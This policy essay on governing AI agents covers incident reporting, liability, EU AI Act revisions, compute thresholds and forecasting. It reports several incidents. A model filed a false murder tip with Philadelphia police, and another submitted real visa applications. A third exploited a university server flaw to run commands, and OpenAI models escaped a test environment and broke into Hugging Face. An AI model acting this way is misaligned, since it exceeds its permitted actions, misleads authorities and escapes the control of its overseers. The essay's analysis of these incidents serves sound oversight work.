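| British regulator's report | January 2026 | None of its own; data-protection law is binding |
| NIST's work on agent standards | Began February 2026 | Voluntary |
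| European Commission's answer on agents | 2026 | Not binding, though the Act is |
| NIST, NSA and CISA's practices | October 2026 | Voluntary |

### A false tip to the Philadelphia police

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (9 October 2026) describes real events on which these rules can be tested. In July the company had the model Claude Haiku 4.5 make up example tasks for randomly selected web pages and carry them out. One page was on a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders. The model filled in the tip form, writing that it remembered seeing someone who matched the description near the street named on the page. It left the contact fields empty and submitted the form. Its instructions prohibited logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, buying things and submitting anything destructive, but did not prohibit submitting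 forms.

Hoefer (2026) recounts another case in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*. Anthropic was testing a model on a practice copy of an American visa application. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on the State Department's website and submitted 20 incomplete applications.

Neither case did much damage. The police website marked the tip as spam and never forwarded it to detectives, and the State Department processed none of the applications. Anthropic considers these cases much less severe than the cybersecurity incidents it reported in July and September. Anthropic is judging its own model, but the police and the State Department both found that nobody had breached their systems.

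It is hard to find a rule that clearly covered either case when it happened. Both took place in the United States during the company's own testing, so the EU AI Act probably did not apply. California's reporting law covers events such as a loss of control that kills or injures someone. Laws against giving officials false information usually apply only when a person knew the information was false, and no person at Anthropic knew it existed.

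The federal practices came out a week after Anthropic's report. Hoefer thinks the visa applications look much like a control incident, and that seems right, since the practice copy was a limit on the task. The police tip is less clear. Anthropic had asked the model to invent tasks and perform them on real websites, and had not forbidden it to submit forms. To call the tip a control incident, one would have to argue that a ban on false statements to the police was implicit and that a single message in a spam folder was "significant". Most people would accept the first claim but might not accept the second.

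On the day of the report, the White House's AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, declared that companies must immediately disclose incidents involving their models and that this was "not optional". Curi, Caputo and Fried (2026), in *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate*, noted that the administration's approach had until then been voluntary, at least in name, and that the statement did not make clear what would happen to a company that failed to report. Days later the task force put Emil Michael, a senior defence official, in charge of designing a reporting process.

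### How soon the authorities knew

| Step | Police tip | Visa applications |
|---|---|---|
| The model submitted the form | 18 July | One in May, 19 in August |
| Anthropic discovered it | 28 September | Late September |
| Anthropic told the authority | 7 October | 8 October |

The police dates come from The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026). The police department called the "two-month delay in detecting and reporting" unacceptable. The police actually found out after 81 days, and Anthropic did not know for the first 72. The State Department learned about the application from May more than four months later.

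A strict reporting deadline would therefore have made little difference. Such deadlines usually run from discovery, and Anthropic told the police nine days after it discovered the tip, well within the 15 days that California allows for much more serious incidents. Even a one-hour deadline would not have shortened the 72 days before the discovery. To do that, a rule would have to require companies to check what their agents are doing. The federal practices recommend such checks, but no American authority had made them compulsory for a case like this.

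According to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), the police did not know about Claude's false tip until Anthropic told them, and only then found it in the website's records. A company that noticed such a tip and kept quiet would have run little risk of being found out. Anthropic deserves some credit for reporting it, although it withheld most of the names and chose which cases to describe.

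Anthropic has since turned off internet access for Claude in all its internal testing. It has also built a tool to block such behaviour, and the tool stopped every case in the report when the company tested it on them. This is weak evidence that the tool would stop new cases, since Anthropic already knew what it was looking for. The company had seen models submit forms they should not have submitted. This happened in three settings, two of them public tests that other laboratories can also run.

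### Whether older law is enough

*AI Agents Navigating Emerging Risks and Compliance Challenges Under EU Law*, from the law firm Steptoe, describes agents as already subject to extensive EU regulation. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) lists the AI Act alongside laws on data protection, cybersecurity, online services and product liability. Several of these laws may apply to one agent at the same time, so on this view a company that uses agents has too many rules to follow.

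Courts and legislators have also handled automated transactions before. American model legislation from 1999, which nearly every state has adopted, allows programs to form a contract even if no person reviewed their actions. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal held Air Canada responsible for a chatbot's false statement about refunds, and rejected the idea that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. The hotel in the example paid out because of a false statement made on the travel company's system. It could rely on the same ordinary principles to ask for its money back, without invoking the AI Act.

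This is persuasive for a simple dispute between two companies that both know what happened. It works less well where the law depends on someone's state of mind, as fraud and computer-misuse offences generally do. In another case from Anthropic's report, a model got an error from a public tool on a university's website. It then found a flaw in a script on the university's server that let it run commands there, and used this to run the tool. A prosecutor could argue that a student who did this meant to break in, but the person who starts an agent may have meant only to use the tool.

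The hotel could claim negligence without proving intent, but it would have to prove that the travel company had been careless. The best evidence would be in the travel company's and the laboratory's logs. The hotel would also have to discover that an agent was involved, which the Philadelphia police had not done on their own. The EU's revised product liability law, which covers software and applies to products sold from 9 December 2026, removes the need to prove carelessness. But it compensates only individuals, and only for certain kinds of damage, so a hotel that lost money on a refund could not use it. Contract law is also unsettled. Hacker and Holweg's two central questions are whether agents' autonomous actions are valid under EU contract law and how the AI Act classifies agents.

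In *Liability Could Rein In Rogue AI Agents. Current Law Falls Short*, Weil (2026) accepts that lawsuits could discipline AI companies but thinks the law must change first. He proposes three changes to make companies answer for their systems' conduct and for catastrophic risks. Ordinary liability is weakest against catastrophes because a company can't pay damages larger than everything it owns, so the threat of such damages deters it no more than the threat of bankruptcy.

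The American government has been relying on liability. Eastland (2026), in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*, expected this to lead to conflicts over who pays. With an agent, the possible payers include the laboratory, the company that set the agent up and the customer who gave it the task.

Liability also discourages disclosure. A candid incident report records what failed and when the engineers knew, and Hoefer points out that this helps a plaintiff as much as it helps anyone trying to prevent the next incident. The task force seems to have noticed the problem. Eastland (2026), in *White House Urges Easing Liability to Encourage AI Disclosure*, reported in November that its officials had recommended easing liability so that companies would disclose more. If that protection covered the harm as well as the report, victims would learn what an agent had done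 to them but be unable to sue for it. They would lose less if the report were kept out of court but the company remained liable for the harm.

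## Ways to update rules when forecasts fail

Any rule for agents rests on guesses about what agents will do, and some of those guesses will be wrong. David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described the general problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is new, a government can change it easily, but nobody knows what harm it will do. Once the harm is clear, changing the technology is slow and expensive because so many people and firms depend on it. One of his cases was lead in petrol. By the time the health risks became a serious public issue, oil companies and carmakers had designed refineries and engines around it.

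Collingridge advised governments to prefer decisions whose errors they could notice early and correct easily, because he did not expect better forecasts to solve this dilemma. On that view, legislators in 2021 who could not predict ChatGPT should have cared at least as much about how quickly they could amend the law as about improving their forecasts.

The Collingridge dilemma, that a technology is hard to change by the time its harms are clear, is milder for software than for petrol engines. OpenAI added privacy notices and an age check within a month of Italy's order restricting ChatGPT, and no carmaker could redesign an engine that fast. But the EU's duties for general-purpose models took effect 976 days after ChatGPT's launch, so the rules for chatbots may be harder to change than the chatbots themselves.

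Rules designed to be revised are usually called adaptive regulation. The legislature sets the aim, and a smaller body can change the details when a stated condition is met. The EU's AI Act contains most of the usual mechanisms for revision, though it has no general requirement for government testing before release.

| Device | What sets it off | Who decides | Time needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amendable list of high-risk uses | A new use, in a listed area, as risky as those already listed | The Commission, unless Parliament or the governments object | Three to six months for objections, after the drafting |
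| Scheduled review | A date in the law | The Commission proposes; Parliament and the governments vote | Usually years |
| Code of practice | An instruction in the law | Companies choose whether to sign | Just over nine months for the first one |
| Expert alert | Suspicion that a model poses a risk across the EU | A majority of the panel, then the Commission | No fixed time |
| Compute threshold | A training run above 10^25 calculations | The developer must report it | Two weeks |
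| Test before release | An agreement with the developer or, in China, a legal duty | The developer or the regulator | Days to months |

### Lists and reviews

The final Act kept the main limit of the 2021 draft, so the Commission can add high-risk uses only within the eight listed areas. Covering medical advice from a general assistant would probably still take a new law.

Reviews are meant to catch such gaps. The Act as adopted in 2024 requires the Commission to reconsider the high-risk uses and the bans every year. The Commission must also consider whether to change the areas those uses fall under, but only by August 2028 and every four years after that. Four years is as long as ChatGPT has existed. A review also guarantees only a report, since Parliament and the governments still have to agree on any change.

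### The 2026 amendments

The Act's first major revision came about because standards bodies and national governments missed their deadlines. The high-risk rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026, and companies could most easily comply by following technical standards, which the Commission had requested from two European standards bodies in May 2023. The bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025 and published the first standard only in October 2026, according to *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that the European Parliament's researchers keep up to date. By March 2026, seven months after the deadline, only eight national governments had told the Commission which office would be the contact point for enforcement, according to 高's report for Chinese business readers, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (2026).

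According to Digital Policy Alert, the Commission proposed a postponement on 19 November 2025, and it took effect on 27 July 2026. That was 250 days later and six days before the deadline. To finish in time, the EU institutions separated the AI amendments from a larger package on digital law and passed them quickly, according to *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, by the law firm White & Case. Rules for the listed high-risk uses now apply from December 2027, and rules for AI inside products such as machinery from August 2028.

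The legislators wrongly assumed that standards bodies and ministries would be ready in two years. Legislating the delay took eight months, which is quick for the EU (the original Act took more than three years), but most of the institutions wanted the delay and faced a fixed date.

Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, calls the amendments "more cosmetic than real". She thinks the Act's requirements for high-risk systems are too strict, and that the amendments delayed them without reducing them. People who want stricter rules can object to the delay itself, since nobody will have to meet the requirements for another year.

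Reopening a law to move a date also lets everyone propose other changes. Parliament wanted to take medical devices, toys, lifts and machinery largely out of the high-risk rules. According to the Council of the European Union's *Revised mandate for negotiations with the European Parliament* (2026), the governments refused and offered a narrower definition of "safety component" instead.

The same amendments show that the EU can act fairly fast on a new harm. They ban AI systems that make sexual images of real people without consent, or images of child sexual abuse. EU governments included a draft of the ban in their negotiating position of March 2026, and the ban applied from 2 December. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) justifies it by citing developments since 2024, including the widespread use of such systems.

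The ban also departs from the idea of intended purpose. A provider breaks the law even if it never meant its system to produce such images, if the outcome is "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible" and the safeguards are inadequate. Such a rule could cover an agent that pursues a harmless goal by harmful means, if legislators could name the means in advance. But elsewhere in the same regulation, they tied the new definition of a safety component more closely to the provider's stated purpose.

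### The AI Office and its code

The AI Office, part of the Commission, enforces the rules on general-purpose models. Legislators left the details to a code of practice, which the office can in principle revise without a vote in Parliament. Nearly a thousand companies, researchers and campaign groups took part in the drafting, according to Uuk. The code was due by 2 May 2025 under the Act but appeared on 10 July, 23 days before the duties began.

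A company that signs the code can use it to show that it complies with the Act. More than twenty companies have signed, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft. Meta refused, and xAI accepted only the chapter on safety and security. Both still have to obey the Act, but they must prove compliance in other ways. Only formal standards create a legal presumption of compliance, so signing the code is not a complete defence. By October 2026 the Commission had not yet requested any such standards for general-purpose models.

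Since 2 August 2026 the AI Office has been able to demand documents, evaluate models, order changes, take models off the market and fine their providers. Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that it sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. It has also opened channels for complaints, whistleblowers and firms that build on other providers' models. Those firms may notice a change in a model's behaviour before officials do.

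The office has more than 125 staff, but only about 40 work in its AI safety unit, according to a *New York Times* figure cited in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026). Axel Voss, the member of Parliament who opposed classifying ChatGPT as high-risk in 2023, said this autumn that enforcement was "not on the level" he would like.

### Sixty experts who can raise an alarm

The Scientific Panel has up to 60 independent experts, none of whom may have a conflict of interest with any AI provider. If a simple majority suspect that a model poses a concrete risk across the EU, they can issue a "qualified alert". The Commission can then investigate the model or place it in the top tier, where stricter duties apply. A third of the members can also request information from a company, although the AI Office may refuse the request. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent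 Experts* (2026) sets out these procedures.

An alert is probably the EU's quickest tool, since it needs neither a new rule nor a fixed number. But the Commission took almost a year to set up the panel. It called for applicants in June 2025 and appointed the members on 1 June 2026, ten months after the duties for models began.

The panel's first known contribution was to suggest questions for the AI Office to put to OpenAI and Anthropic, a more modest step than an alert. Members suggested them after several cases in which models had escaped their developers' control. According to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*, the office asked about every instance in which a model had "breached containment", whether it had affected the EU, and what the companies had changed since.

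### A forecast of 10^25 calculations

When negotiators agreed on the law's training-compute threshold in December 2023, they were in effect predicting that few models would use more than 10^25 calculations in training, and that only those models would be unusually dangerous.

A model's training takes roughly six calculations per parameter for each token of text. Meta's Llama 3.1 has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on about 15.6 trillion tokens:

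6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25

That is nearly four times the threshold. Meta released the model for anyone to download in July 2024, nine days before the Act entered into force.

Jack Clark (2024), a co-founder of Anthropic, predicted in *What does 10^25 versus 10^26 mean?* that the EU would have to regulate far more companies than it expected, probably including France's Mistral. Kumar and Manning (2025) estimated in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* that between 103 and 306 models would exceed the EU's threshold by the end of 2028. By April 2026, tens of models were about to cross it, according to Bertuzzi's *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026).

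The Commission can change the threshold by itself, and the Act requires it to do so when necessary. Bertuzzi (2025) reports in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* that France and Germany had been pressing for a higher one since at least July 2025, to spare their own companies. Yoshua Bengio and other experts also favoured a revision, and a way for companies to rebut the presumption of danger. The threshold was still 10^25 in the official text of July 2026 (European Commission, *Article 51*), evidently because the Commission couldn't decide how to change it.

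Part of the difficulty is that there are good arguments for moving the threshold in either direction. The Act defines "high-impact capabilities" as those that match or exceed the most advanced models', a definition quoted in *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (2025). The most advanced models use more compute every year, so a threshold meant to catch only them has to rise. But a given ability gets cheaper. If the compute needed for it halves every eight months, as Epoch AI estimated for language models, then three years bring four and a half halvings:

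10^25 / 2^4.5 ≈ 4 × 10^23

By that estimate, a developer could now match a late-2023 model trained with compute right at the threshold, using little more compute than it took to train GPT-3. Anyone who thought such a model was dangerous in itself should want the threshold lowered.

Developers can also build a highly capable model without a large training run. *Beyond Training* (2026) lists four ways that Pistillo and Villalobos identified: training a smaller model further, reusing parts of existing models, enlarging a trained model, and letting a model use more compute while it answers. None of the regimes the paper compares imposes a duty based on the compute a model uses to answer.

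Training compute is still useful as a trigger, but it works better as a reason to examine a model than as a measure of its danger. A company knows roughly how much compute it will use before training begins, and so before anyone can test the model. The European Commission can also classify a model below the compute threshold as a systemic risk. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (2026) argues that the Commission should classify ESM3 this way, a biology model that took about 10^24 calculations to train. For models that power agents, the Commission says that autonomy or tool use can be decisive.

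### Measuring ability or use instead

A law could tie duties directly to what a model can do. But *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), which argues for the power to pause AI development, rejects evaluations as the main trigger because they can't cover every risk. The measurements are also imprecise. Suppose extra duties applied to any agent with a time horizon above 24 hours. METR's confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6 included 24 hours, so a regulator could not have shown whether the model exceeded the threshold. A company that wants to avoid the duties also has little reason to test thoroughly for the capability.

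The number of users is easier to establish. The EU's Digital Services Act, which legislators adopted in October 2022, puts extra duties on any online platform or search engine with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU. The Commission has since designated ChatGPT a "Very Large Online Search Engine" under the act. OpenAI must now assess risks such as those to elections and minors, whatever purpose it states for the product. A law finished the month before ChatGPT's launch could cover its mass use because the drafters set a threshold based on user numbers and didn't have to guess which services would reach it. However, the designation took more than three years, and it gives no control over how OpenAI trains its models.

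### Testing before release

Most government testing before release has been voluntary. At the Bletchley summit in November 2023, several companies promised to let governments test new models, but Politico reported in April 2024 that most had not yet given Britain's AI Safety Institute access before release. Late in 2024, the institute and its American counterpart published the results of joint pre-release tests of models from Anthropic and OpenAI. In China, a company must pass a security assessment before it offers a chatbot that could influence public opinion.

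The EU's AI Act generally exempts testing done before a model's release, which leaves a gap because testing agents can itself be dangerous. In July 2026 OpenAI models escaped from a restricted test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. The *New York Times*, as summarised in Uuk's October newsletter, called this a murky area for enforcement. Brando Benifei, who helped lead Parliament's work on the Act, complained that the EU had learned of the break-in from a company's blog post.

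### What forecasters could supply

Forecasts can help with all of this even if they are often wrong. Suppose that drafting a rule in advance costs C, and that being unprepared when it is needed costs L. Drafting is worthwhile if the probability p of needing it satisfies:

p > C / L

If being unprepared is ten times as bad as spending the effort to draft rules, a 10% chance of needing the rules is enough to justify drafting them. A careful forecaster in 2022 might have given a one-in-three chance that a chatbot would have 100 million users by the end of 2025, which is well above that threshold.

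Forecasting questions have to look further ahead than the time it takes to draft a rule. Even the hurried amendments of 2026 took eight months, so a forecast of next quarter's scores would help a parliament little. The most useful questions would probably be about use and spending, which forecasters have underestimated most persistently since 2022. They could ask how many Europeans will seek medical advice from a chatbot each week in two years' time, or how much the largest training run will cost. According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), the AI Office has started to take stock of capabilities, incidents and the automation of AI research, and presented the results to its advisers in November. The office could add a forecast to each item and score it a year later.

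Governments have tried forecasting on other subjects. Between 2011 and 2015, the research arm of the American intelligence agencies ran a large forecasting tournament, in which the psychologist Philip Tetlock's team identified the first superforecasters. The tournament showed that training and teamwork make forecasters more accurate. British officials have made forecasts on an internal platform called Cosmic Bazaar since 2020. No trial seems to have tested whether accurate forecasts lead to better rules.

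AI companies could keep better records of what they expect from a release. The evidence of what OpenAI's staff expected of ChatGPT comes mainly from recollections. Before each release, a company could write down how many users it expects, how it thinks people will use the model and which incidents it considers likely, and give these forecasts to the regulator afterwards. They would probably be too low, as OpenAI's were, but a regulator could compare several years of forecasts with actual outcomes to estimate by how much.

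The Act already requires some reporting of unreleased models. A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of passing the compute threshold, or of learning that a model will pass it, and a company may train a model months before launching it. GPT-4 finished training in August 2022 with about 2 × 10^25 calculations, by Epoch AI's estimate. If the rule had existed then and OpenAI had been planning a European release, the Commission would have heard of the model a few weeks before the Czech presidency proposed to postpone the duties for general-purpose systems. It would have learned the size of the training run but not what the model could do.

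The accuracy of such reports depends on the companies' honesty. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) finds that no regime has an independent technical way to check reported compute or detect unreported training runs. Three European organisations asked EU leaders this autumn to build that capacity, because the strictest duties depend on what companies declare about themselves.

### The price of flexible rules

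Alerts that are easy to trigger will often be false. For example, two of 100 models in the top tier might pose a serious new danger. If the Scientific Panel flags 90% of the dangerous models and 10% of the others, it will issue about 1.8 correct alerts and 9.8 false ones, so fewer than one alert in six will be right. That error rate is tolerable if an alert leads to questions, but if it took a model off the market, companies would have good reason to fight every alert, and officials would soon learn to ignore the panel.

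Rules that can change are also harder to plan around. A company that had spent money to be ready for the high-risk rules by August 2026 gained nothing over one that had waited, and other companies will have noticed. Loosely worded codes cause trouble too. Fifteen months after the Code of Practice appeared, the European Commission published *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), a legal analysis of a single commitment in the code, on who inside a company is responsible for managing serious risks. The analysis starts with the ordinary meaning of the words and ends with a checklist.

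Industry has an advantage in any process of continual revision. Journalists cover parliamentary votes, but few people follow the fourth revision of a technical annex, and most of those who do are paid to follow it. The AI Office chairs a task force of companies that have signed the code, and it needs them because they know the most about the models. Governments can also press a company's case, as France and Germany did over the compute threshold. Publishing drafts and meeting records and paying independent experts to attend would help, but the companies would still know more than the other participants.

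Finally, legislators may prepare for a change that is slow to arrive. Germany amended its traffic law in 2017 for cars that drive themselves while a driver stays ready to take over, but its regulator did not approve the first such car until December 2021. The early law seems to have done little harm, because it imposed no duties until someone built such a car. A rule requiring every carmaker to prepare for automated driving in 2017 would have cost much more.
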